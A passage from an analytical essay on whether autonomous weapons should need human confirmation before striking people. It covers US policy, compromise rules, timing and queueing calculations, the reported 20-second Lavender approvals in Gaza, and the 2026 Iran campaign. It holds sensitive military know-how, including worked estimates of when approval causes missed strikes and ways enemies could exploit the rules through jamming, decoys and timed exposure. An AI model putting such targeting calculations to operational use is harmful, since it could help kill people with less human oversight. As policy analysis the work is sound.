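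Unlike a confirmation rule for strikes on people, Sauer's distinction is between incoming munitions and nearly everything else, so attacks on tanks and buildings might also need more human control. For example, a frigate on the open sea could leave its defences in automatic mode for short periods if they were designed to fire only at anti-ship missiles. But if a tank in a city had an AI-assisted gun, a person would have to trigger every shell and know enough about the surroundings to make an informed decision.

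The tank example challenges the claim that there is always time for a human decision. Distances in the street are short, and an enemy with a rocket launcher may be at a window for only a few seconds. Sauer's rule depends on the risk to bystanders, so it lets the frigate, which has more open space around it, fire automatically. It requires a human decision for the tank, even though waiting for one could get the crew killed.

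Russell has also made concessions. In 2019 he joined a private meeting of supporters and opponents that discussed banning only small anti-personnel weapons, which would have let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. He thinks such a ban would be better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

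### "Rarely" is not "never"

The critics' best reply is that some moments in a battle matter far more than others. They accept that most soldiers are slow, that an attacker can watch many of them beforehand, and that most strikes could wait for a person's approval. But if requiring approval makes an army miss 2 strikes in every 100, the loss is small only if those 2 matter no more than the other 98.

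The strikes that cannot wait may well matter more than those that can. Soldiers under drones try to stay hidden, and one reason they come out is to do something dangerous to the enemy. Suppose a two-man team steps out of a doorway, fires a rocket at the first vehicle on the only bridge, and steps back inside to reload. The team is in view for six seconds, and the vehicle it hits blocks the bridge for everyone behind. The army could lose the crossing because it missed that one chance to strike, even if it had all the time it wanted for every other strike that day.

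The vehicle's protective system could still shoot down the rocket automatically, but firing back is a harder case. Sauer noted in 2016 that machines that automatically return fire at the source of incoming munitions already raise some of the same questions as autonomous weapons. The rule allows the machine to fire back immediately at a launcher on a lorry, but if a man fired the rocket from his shoulder, the machine has to wait for human confirmation, and he may fire again in the meantime.

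Defenders can answer that the rule doesn't slow down soldiers with rifles. A soldier who sees the team in the doorway, aims and shoots has made the human decision the rule requires. So the danger is greatest where a machine faces the enemy and none of its own side's soldiers are close enough to shoot. Such places are becoming more common, because keeping soldiers out of them is one of the main reasons armies buy the machines.

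## Rules that allow exceptions

If only a few strikes on people can't wait for approval, a confirmation rule could exempt them. Several compromises try to do this, and they differ in which strikes go ahead without approval and who decides. American policy doesn't require confirmation, even with exceptions, but it is the usual reference point because officials often talk as if it did.

### What the United States requires

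Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that senior officials keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023 and deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". By his account, a commander exercises the human judgment the directive requires when authorising a missile that finds its own target and can't be recalled.

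The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, including weapons that attack people. It requires two extra reviews by senior officials for some of them, one before the Pentagon starts buying the weapon and one before troops use it. Horowitz expects it to be easier to show that a weapon works against ships or aircraft than against individual people.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, is less critical in *The End of the Loop*. He thinks the Pentagon already applies "meaningful human control" in a disjointed way and should adopt it openly, defining it as a person's ability to understand and shape what a system does. He also points out that the directive governs weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only suggests targets to a person.

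On June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* adds that the update was supposed to preserve the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Later in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Small Wars Journal says the provision would block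 removing people from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. That seems too strong, because a weapon that an operator can stop may still attack without an operator's confirmation.

On October 22, while the bill's contents were still undecided, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits. Congress has enacted narrower measures. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision on legal reviews and on notification when the Pentagon waives requirements of the directive.

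The House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, from Representative Tokuda of Hawaii, is the proposal that sounds most like a confirmation rule. It would require a human to approve the decision to operate any weapon, unless the Secretary of Defense waives the requirement. Even without a waiver, the text could allow an automatic gun to choose its own targets, because an officer who switches the gun on has approved the decision to operate it.

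The Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials are working to set up a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

### Five compromises

The table shows how far each compromise answers the objections about speed, numbers and jamming. It has no separate column for enemies who ignore the rule, because they gain only from any delays and idle drones the rule still causes.

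| Compromise | Speed | Numbers | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an area and a period | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let a person veto strikes | Mostly | Partly | Only if the weapon may attack without a link |
| Allow autonomy in self-defence | For defenders | For defenders | For defenders |
| Approve a whole group | If the operator sees the group early | Partly | If approval comes before the link breaks |
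| Allow autonomy where there are no civilians | In those places | In those places | In those places |

### An area and a time limit

Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, made the case for approving an area in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Under his seven principles, a person must decide to start an attack, but the weapon may then complete it alone within limits of law, space and time. Hvylya reports a similar proposal from David Petraeus, the retired general, and a co-author named Flanagan. They want commanders to program geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for aborting, and to plan for losing communications.

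This meets every military objection but gives up confirmation, so the limits have to provide all the protection. Work describes one case in which the Pentagon decided that the limits were not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a loitering weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. The weapon could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they worried that it would hit the wrong thing, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

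The box must also be large when the target is on foot. A man walking at 5 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres after one hour, and of about 314 after two, because the area grows with the square of the time. After less than an hour and a half, an officer would need a box as large as the LOCAAS one, about 160 square kilometres, to be sure the man was still inside it.

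So there will always be a reason to make the box bigger or keep it open longer. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this might happen, though they intend it as a recommendation. Like Heins, they want to extend mission command to machines, so that the commander sets a purpose and some limits and the machine works out the rest.

In one invented example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The robot's message doesn't get through, so it starts the detour without approval, and the commander approves it partway along.

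Acting first and getting permission afterwards is good judgment in an ambulance. But an armed drone that did the same would strike outside the approved area, and later permission would not help anyone it hit by mistake. The enemy can also exploit the limits by leaving the approved area once its edges become obvious, or by moving in among the civilians inside it.

### A veto

Under a veto rule, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it, as in some modes of the Patriot and Aegis air defences. A paper from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, says human commanders must remain able to intervene, redirect or terminate at every level. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, also favours keeping a human on the loop and argues that the preference is "more than a normative one".

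*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, uses the word "tether" for the same link and calls it the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. The two uses together pose a problem for supporters of a veto, because a veto needs a working link for as long as the operator is supposed to be able to stop the attack, while confirmation needs one only when the operator approves the target. If the weapon has to turn back when the link fails, a veto is harder to maintain under jamming than confirmation is. If the weapon may carry on, an enemy can remove the veto by jamming the link, even though the veto may protect that enemy's own surrendering soldiers.

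A veto also does little good if there is no time to use it. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. An operator certifies the target, but a former operator said this kind of involvement starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to. DiNapoli concludes that placing a person "in" or "on" the loop doesn't show whether the person is doing anything useful. He also doesn't think every system needs a way for people to intervene, because armed forces already use some without one.

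Work uses a different example, the CBU-105, to object to compulsory supervision. This bomb, which the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions called skeets, which each pick out an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. Work fears that commanders would go back to unguided weapons and kill more bystanders. But skeets attack vehicles, so a confirmation rule for strikes on people wouldn't cover them. The example counts against a general duty to supervise, which is what Work was discussing.

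A commander can weaken a veto without formally removing it, by giving one supervisor more weapons to watch or by shortening the delay before each attack. An enemy can get the same result by sending more targets at once.

### Self-defence

The Phalanx gun on navy ships is the best existing model for an emergency exception. Horowitz explains that an operator normally controls it directly, but switches it to automatic when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than the operator can handle. The exceptions that Anthropic reportedly offered the Pentagon were also for defence, as was the one in Heins's proposed ban.

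Applied to people, this exception would let a gun on the edge of a base fire without human confirmation only once attackers were about to overrun the position. It would answer the objections about speed and numbers where delay is most likely to get soldiers killed. Jamming would hardly matter either, since a fixed gun can use a cable. But the exception would not help an attacking army whose drones have lost contact with their operators.

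The gun would stop requiring human confirmation when attackers overrun a position, which is when people are hardest to tell apart. Defenders are moving among the attackers, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender. Some mines avoid this problem because a person has to trigger them, but that works only if someone is still there to do it.

"Self-defence" can also easily be interpreted too broadly. An army that captures a hill is soon defending it, and a drone patrolling ten kilometres in front of a trench is arguably protecting the trench. An enemy might also send decoys to trigger the guns' automatic mode, or push civilians or prisoners towards the guns. A narrower exception could apply only within a set distance of the defended position, and end the automatic mode after a few minutes unless an officer renews it. These limits would rule out the patrolling drone but would not prevent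 an enemy from using decoys.

### One decision for a group

Group approval is the only one of the five compromises that satisfies the confirmation rule. The larger the groups, the fewer operators it requires. It helps with speed and jamming only if the operator can see the group early, while the link still works. The operator doesn't check each person separately, and so may miss a medic, a prisoner, or a man who has thrown away his rifle.

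The CBU-105's physical limits keep the group it attacks fixed. It works best over an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, and its skeets strike within seconds, so anyone new has little time to wander in. A drone that can follow a squad for half an hour has no such limits. A commander could also stretch the word "group" from six soldiers in a trench to a battalion spread through a town, most of whose soldiers no operator has seen. The enemy's best responses are to scatter or to mix with people outside the group.

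### Places without civilians

Work's history includes a weapon that needed no human confirmation because there was almost nobody it could hit by mistake. The US Navy introduced the CAPTOR mine in 1979. It sat in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Horowitz similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield.

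A rule could allow autonomous strikes on people only in places with no civilians. This would remove the military objections there, but not in towns and villages, where armies do a lot of their fighting. It also would not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

On land, somebody has to establish that the civilians have left. A commander in a hurry could order them to leave and then treat anyone still there as a fighter, even though old people and farmers stay behind and the law requires armies to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. An enemy who understood the rule could keep a few families near the front to prevent the weapons from being used, so the rule would give armies a new reason to put civilians in danger.

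### Do exceptions stay exceptional?

One worry about exceptions for emergencies is that emergencies are common in war. If an army's weapons have an automatic mode, an officer who is short of operators can on most days cite an emergency to justify using it.

Phalanx is evidence that an exception needn't become normal practice. By Horowitz's account, navies have had its automatic mode for decades and people still normally control the gun. But crews have a selfish reason to be careful with automatic air defences. According to Work, the ability to return to human control matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby, since a mistake could kill the crew's own side. When an automatic weapon is used against enemy infantry, its mistakes will more often kill surrendering enemies or local civilians. The officer who chose the mode has less to lose, so it would be unwise to expect the same restraint.

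Defenders of exceptions reply that a rule without them would be worse, because soldiers will break it to save their lives. Hill and Gerras already expect overloaded operators to change settings without permission, and a commander whose platoon is about to die would have a much stronger justification for breaking the rule. Defenders argue that nobody will take the rule seriously after that.

The United States has one strict rule on human control. In its 2022 nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Even Horowitz, who dislikes the phrase "human in the loop," thinks it arguably makes sense there. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has had to keep that promise in a nuclear war, whereas infantry would have to follow a confirmation rule every day.

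An open breach of a rule is easier to recognise than an exception that has slowly grown. The record-keeping in the Senate draft could help reveal such growth if it also logged which mode a weapon was in. An army that used its emergency mode for half of its strikes in a month would then find it hard to justify those strikes as emergencies.

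## Whether there is time to confirm

An emergency exception is worth its risks only if some strikes on people can't wait for confirmation. Critics who say that human confirmation is too slow seldom state how long the target stays within reach or how long the operator takes to answer. With those two numbers, plus the speed of the machine and the munition, anyone can work out whether waiting for approval would make a particular strike too late.

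### When waiting loses the strike

Approval has to fit into the slack, the part of the engagement window that processing and flight leave over. The approval time is the link delay plus the time the operator takes to look and decide, so the rule loses only the strikes for which

0 ≤ slack < approval time

The critics' argument about speed depends on strikes where a fully autonomous weapon would hit in time but waiting for human confirmation would make it too late. With less time available, even the autonomous weapon would miss, and with more, the munition would still land in time despite the delay. If the target is a man about to fire a rocket, "in time" means before he fires, even if he then stays in view for an hour.

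The figures in these three illustrative cases are invented.

| Case | Window | Processing | Flight | Slack | Approval time | If the weapon waits before firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patrol that a drone has watched for ten minutes | 600 s | 2 s | 30 s | 568 s | 20 s | Hit |
| Soldiers unloading a lorry, with an attack drone a minute away | 70 s | 2 s | 60 s | 8 s | 20 s | Missed |
| A soldier exposed to a remotely operated gun | 4 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2.5 s | 5 s | Missed |

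The operator needs 20 seconds to approve a strike on the patrol and has more than nine minutes, which is long enough to call a superior or a lawyer. But the result depends on how much checking the rule requires. If an army required ten minutes of study once the patrol was in view, even the patrol would get away. Each extra second of checking adds a second to the range of time windows in which requiring confirmation loses the target.

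### Approving during the flight

In the lorry case, waiting before launch takes 2 + 20 + 60 = 82 seconds, which is 12 too many. But a confirmation rule only requires approval before the weapon applies force, so the drone can take off first. If the operator studies the picture while the drone flies, the two delays overlap, and the condition for a hit is

processing time + the longer of approval time and flight time ≤ engagement window

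The drone sets off after 2 seconds, receives the operator's answer at 22 seconds, and hits the soldiers at 62 seconds, exactly when an autonomous weapon would have. The operator could take far longer than 20 seconds. If the drone needs its last 5 seconds to turn away safely, the answer can arrive as late as 55 seconds after launch without delaying the strike.

An operator can confirm a strike after launch only if the munition can break off its attack. A loitering drone can circle and try again, but a shell can't. If the operator refuses the strike, the army may still lose the munition. The operator also needs a working link to the drone while it is in the air, which jamming may prevent.

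Flight time also explains why the losing band is mostly a problem for guns. If the soldier exposed for 4 seconds faced the lorry drone instead of the gun, the slack would be minus 58 seconds, and removing the operator wouldn't help, because a slow munition misses people who appear briefly. When people stay in view for longer, the munition's flight gives the operator time to answer, whereas a bullet arrives too soon for that.

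A drone that drops grenades is an intermediate case. Ignoring air resistance, a grenade takes about 4 seconds to fall 80 metres. If the soldier stands still for 10 seconds and the software needs half a second, about 5.5 seconds remain for a person to approve the strike, so a five-second approval would just fit. In practice, the pilot is often already watching the soldier through the drone's camera and so needs less time.

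### Choosing the target before the moment to fire

In the third case, the gun would hit the soldier after 1.5 seconds if it fired without human approval. If approval took five seconds, the shot would arrive at 6.5 seconds, 2.5 seconds after he got behind the wall.

Those five seconds can vary. An operator who is already watching the right gap in the wall might answer in one second, including the link delay, and the bullet would then arrive at 2.5 seconds, while the soldier is still exposed. But nobody can learn much about a stranger in one second. Unless the operator watched the same man earlier, they have probably decided in advance to shoot whoever appears, which amounts to approving strikes on a class of people.

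A better way to save time is to separate the choice of target from the timing of the shot. With some rifle sights, the shooter marks a target and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when the barrel lines up. Similarly, the operator of a remote gun could approve a particular man while he was walking behind a fence or standing too near a bystander, and the gun would fire when it had a clear shot. It would then need only 1.5 seconds, the same as an autonomous gun.

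Suppose the operator's approval arrives a second and a half after a soldier ducks behind a wall. The gun could store the approval and fire the next time he comes up, so that the shot is delayed rather than lost. But its sensors can't detect what happens behind the wall, and the next person to appear may be a medic, or the same soldier with his hands up. If approval lapses whenever the sensors lose the target, the operator has to start again. Otherwise, the gun's software has to identify whether this is the person the operator chose. An army could let approval last only a few seconds, which would reduce the risk of shooting the wrong person but not remove it.

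The radio link can take up much of the approval time. Scharre told the UN meeting, in the CNAS statement, that a person could authorise strikes on newly found targets over a connection about as fast as a 56K dial-up modem of the 1990s. Such a modem carries at most 7 kilobytes a second, so a compressed still picture of 35 kilobytes would take 5 seconds to arrive. That delay hardly matters for the patrol, but for the soldier at the wall it is twice the available slack, and it passes before the operator has seen him. A gun of this kind would therefore need a much faster radio or a cable.

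### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long a person takes to approve a strike on another person is 20 seconds, the time Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target from Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a tool that rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups. According to Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, it rated almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100, and the list of potential targets at one point reached 37,000 people.

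The 20-second figure comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and they normally spent the 20 seconds checking that the person was male. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* gives a fuller quotation, in which one officer describes spending "20 seconds for each target at this stage" and doing dozens a day.

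The six are anonymous, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The IDF (2024), Israel's military, rejects the report as completely false. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly argue that such tools belong to "a very preliminary" part of the process.

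The 20 seconds may have been nearly all the human checking a target received, or one step among several. The IDF gives no times for the other steps. Either way, the figure doesn't show that the officers had only 20 seconds available.

The reported method of the strikes suggests that officers had much longer. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom Lavender had marked and enabled the army to kill them in their homes, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. A man who goes home for the night usually stays for hours, which leaves time to confirm a strike even if the bomb takes a few minutes to reach him. An officer could have spent 20 minutes reviewing the man's file without missing the chance to strike, and could have done most of that work before the man got home.

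The approvals also took up little of the officers' working day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. According to the Lieber Institute article, Lavender produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks. Giving each of them ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 19 officers working eight hours a day. An hour each would have taken about 110 officers. Finding that many trained people in the middle of a war is hard, but it is a staffing problem that a large army can do something about. A simpler explanation for the hurry, from Meyer's summary, is that the list was very long and the officers thought most of the people on it were unimportant.

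Israel had wanted to speed up its strikes for some time. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, describes an Israeli programme called Momentum, which aimed to destroy targets "within seconds" of a sensor identifying them. That speed would be useful against a rocket crew about to drive away, but it gains almost nothing against a man asleep at home. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judges in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

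Lavender is evidence that an army will hurry its approvals even when the targets give it no reason to. It is weaker evidence that people can't keep up with machines, though critics of human approval sometimes cite it for that. Whether checking only that the target is a man protects anybody is a separate question.

### Where American strikes lose time

American air strikes have usually taken much longer to prepare than to approve. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the standard planning cycle for air operations at 72 hours. A ten-minute approval is about 0.2% of that. Commanders can't wait three days to strike a target that may move, so they use a faster process, called time-sensitive targeting, to redirect aircraft or missiles at short notice. Minutes matter in that process, but a person's decision takes up only some of them. Somebody also has to find the target,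 work out exactly where it is, pick a weapon and pass the details on.

AI has shortened these other steps most. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System program, did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of US Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He was talking about warning crews of threats, but information about targets travels in much the same way.

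Faster machines can leave more time for human approval, which is roughly the opposite of what Kendall and Work feared. Suppose some fighters stop at a farmhouse for 40 minutes. If the army needs 30 minutes to process and pass on the information, and the missile flies for 5, only 5 minutes remain for approval, so a ten-minute approval would come too late. If the army needs 3 seconds instead of 30 minutes, nearly 35 minutes remain, which is more than enough for the same approval.

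Commanders may prefer to use the saved time for more strikes, though. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI in Ukraine had cut decision times from hours to minutes, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A few minutes is still many times longer than 20 seconds. Mysyshyn doubted that the person always had the information, time or ability to challenge the machine, and said that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control".

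### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the largest test so far of how fast a military can strike while saying that people approve every strike. The Washington Institute counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 after a month. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

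On the first day, US forces hit a target every 86 seconds on average. Over the whole 38 days, the average interval was a little more than four minutes, or about three minutes and 20 seconds on O'Connor's dates. These intervals would equal the time available for each decision only if one person approved every strike, one after another. If 50 officers had shared the first day's targets and worked 12 hours each, each would have had 36 minutes per target. The opening strikes of a planned war can also be approved days or weeks before it starts.

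Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when, but that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He was describing software that sifts data, so he didn't mean that people approved strikes in seconds. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls the claim that they did a persistent misunderstanding. Other commanders have said that AI supports the decision to strike without controlling it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

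Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and Cooper didn't say how long his officers took, so the two accounts are hard to compare. Even if officers make every final decision, as Cooper says, they could still be making them too quickly.

Most of the targets did not require a quick decision. DefenseScoop lists missile and drone sites, command centres, ships, air defences and communications. Some of these can move, but many are buildings. They are also objects, so a confirmation rule for strikes on people would not have applied to most of the campaign. One exception on the first day was the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a decision that an army seems very unlikely to leave to software.

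The worst known mistake of the campaign also involved a fixed target. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings by late November. If the reports are right, any hurry came from the campaign's schedule, since the building would still have been there after someone checked a newer photograph.

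By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Human approval had evidently not kept the Americans from striking most of their targets. They had still not won the war, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that the faster side wins, though little can be inferred from it about a fight between equals, where the enemy might destroy the aircraft before they struck any targets.

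### Missiles and rockets

Defending against a missile or a rocket can leave no time for a person to confirm the shot. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) says people can't possibly react fast enough to protect vehicles from anti-tank rockets. A rocket that starts 100 metres away and flies at an assumed 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. In that time, even an operator with a finger on the button would barely have begun to move. Approving the shot while the interceptor is in flight can't help either, because that flight is even shorter.

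Long-range missiles leave more time than one might expect. The Pentagon's example of a threat too fast for people, Emil Michael's hypersonic missile, gave the defenders 90 seconds, more than four times as long as officers in Gaza reportedly spent on each person. If the interceptor needs 60 seconds to fly and the software needs 5, 25 seconds remain for a person to decide. That is just enough for a 20-second approval when there is one missile, but it may not be enough when several arrive together.

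The slack test can show whether an answer will arrive in time, but not whether it will be right. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

### Which fights fall inside the losing band

In most of the situations that defenders of the confirmation rule have in mind, there is ample time to confirm a strike. Drones can watch patrols, supply parties and men digging trenches for minutes at a time, and attacks on named individuals allow the most time of all.

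The strikes inside the band are mostly short-range shots by remotely operated guns. One example is a shot at the soldier who can sprint behind a wall in 2 seconds. A gun that needs 1.5 seconds to process the target and hit it can hit him if it fires without confirmation, but it will miss if it waits for a person to confirm, because only half a second is left. People are exposed for similarly short times in doorways, at windows and at the edges of trenches, and when an unmanned vehicle turns a corner close to them.

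In some of those encounters the soldier will shoot first. If he needs 3 seconds to notice the vehicle, aim and fire, an automatic gun would hit him at 1.5 seconds, but a gun that waits 5 seconds for approval would be destroyed before the answer arrived. Unless the gun was protecting people behind it, the army would lose only a machine, which it bought to take such losses in place of soldiers. The rule doesn't apply to other unmanned vehicles, so the gun may fire at once if it meets one.

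Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* quotes a 2017 open letter in which more than 100 AI and robotics experts warned of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Combat between machines may well become that fast. But this common warning is weaker for strikes on people on foot, because better software doesn't make them move any faster.

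The critics' strongest reply is that soldiers can change what they do. A man who shows himself for 2 seconds risks death from a gun that fires without waiting for an operator. If he knows that the gun has to wait and takes 6.5 seconds to hit anything, he can repeatedly stand up for 6 seconds, fire a rocket and duck. The two-man team at the bridge needed no more time than that. An enemy who learned the approval time would plan around it, and more strikes would fall into the losing band.

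The share of strikes lost to confirmation depends on how long soldiers are usually exposed. If exposures to the gun were spread evenly between 0 and 60 seconds, a five-second approval time would lose one strike in twelve. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, it would lose half. An operator who was already watching and needed only one second would lose one in 60 in the first case and one in ten in the second. These distributions are invented, and the figures from Gaza and Iran can't replace them because they describe how quickly officers worked, not how long people stayed in view.

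Armies could measure whether operators have time to confirm strikes. Drone video normally carries a time stamp, so an analyst could record when each person came into view, when the operator approved the strike and when the chance to strike ended. The analyst would have to include people who got away, because a log of completed strikes omits those missed while waiting for approval.

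## Swarms and mass attacks

An operator who has time to confirm one strike may not have time to confirm fifty. The slack test can't settle this objection, because it looks at one target at a time. Critics usually put the objection in terms of swarms, but they use the word for three quite different fights:

- Enemy drones attack, and the defender has to shoot them down. The confirmation rule doesn't apply, because drones are objects.
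- An army sends its own swarm to attack enemy soldiers. The rule applies, but the army chooses when to attack and how many people to attack at once.
- A large number of people rush a guarded position. The rule applies, and the enemy sets the pace.

The rule is most likely to cause a defeat when people rush a position, because late approvals there can get the defenders killed.

### Drones against drones

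When drones fight drones, a side that fires faster can use fewer of them. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a swarm flying at a valuable target, such as a ship, while a second swarm took off to stop it. Each drone fired at the nearest enemy and was more likely to hit at short range. The researchers varied the number of drones on each side, their rate of fire and the range of their weapons.

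The results tended to flip from one extreme to the other. With too few defenders, nearly all the attackers survived, and with enough defenders, nearly none did. The tipping point depended on what the paper calls the effective number of attackers:

effective attackers ≈ A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

A depends on the weapons' ranges. If the defenders' range is at least about 0.6 of the attackers' range, A is roughly 5e^(−1.8 × defenders' range ÷ attackers' range). To win, the defenders need about twice as many drones as there are effective attackers.

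Suppose 50 drones attack, and the defender can buy one of two models. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two-thirds of their range. The other matches the attackers' rate of fire and range. By the formula, the defender needs about 99 of the fast-firing drones but only about 83 of the others, so the extra range is worth more than the faster fire. If the defenders' range is very short, the effective number of attackers rises by a factor of 10 to 100.

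Tactics also mattered. In one run with identical weapons on both sides, 40 attackers destroyed all 40 defenders, apparently because the attackers flew around the defenders, which did not try to dodge.

If waiting for human approval halved the defenders' rate of fire in such a fight, the formula implies that they would need roughly 1.5 times as many drones, because 2^0.6 is about 1.5. Clark and colleagues stress that these numbers come from their models and may not hold for real drones. Even if the numbers are exactly right, they are a reason to let drones shoot at drones automatically, which the confirmation rule already allows.

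### How many decisions operators can make

When the targets are people, each request for approval takes up some of an operator's time. If requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. To keep it from growing without limit, an army needs

number of operators > arrivals per second × seconds per decision

Suppose 200 attackers come into view over 300 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to decide on each. The decisions take 2,000 seconds in total, so the army needs at least 7 operators to keep up (2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 6.7).

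Seven operators is a bare minimum, because attackers don't arrive at even intervals. Each of the seven would be busy 95% of the time, so if attackers appear at random and some decisions take longer than others, the average request in a long attack would wait about 26 seconds before anyone looked at it. An eighth operator would cut that wait to about 4 seconds.

Having slightly too few operators isn't necessarily a disaster, because a real attack ends. If the 200 attackers arrive evenly, six operators need 333 seconds to review them all, finishing about half a minute after the last attacker appears. One operator would need 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, and the attackers would be inside the position long before then.

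Group approval makes a much bigger difference. If the same 200 people come in squads of ten, there are only 20 decisions to make, and 20 ÷ 300 × 10 = 0.67. One operator can handle them and is busy 67% of the time. But squads will sometimes arrive while the operator is looking at another one. In the simplest model of a queue with one server,

average wait = share of time busy × decision time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

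which here is 0.67 × 10 ÷ 0.33, or 20 seconds. The decision itself takes another 10. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 90 metres in those 30 seconds, so the sensors have to pick up the squad at least that far before the point where the gun must stop it. If every decision took exactly 10 seconds, the average wait would fall to 10.

This assumes that looking at ten people takes no longer than looking at one. If looking at ten takes 30 seconds, the army needs three operators instead of one. If it takes 100 seconds, the army needs seven, as many as it would without group approval. So group approval saves operators only to the extent that they look less carefully at each person, or can see something about the squad as a whole, such as ten men with rifles advancing in a line.

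The guns also limit how many people an army can engage. If a gun takes 5 seconds to turn, aim and fire at each person, it can engage 60 people in 300 seconds. Two guns can engage at most 120, however quickly the army approves strikes, and four operators approving one person at a time would be enough to keep both guns firing. An automatic mode would help only if the army had more guns than its operators could keep firing.

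### Flying drones and approving strikes

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise. A common estimate is

fan-out = time a robot can work alone ÷ time it then needs from the operator + 1

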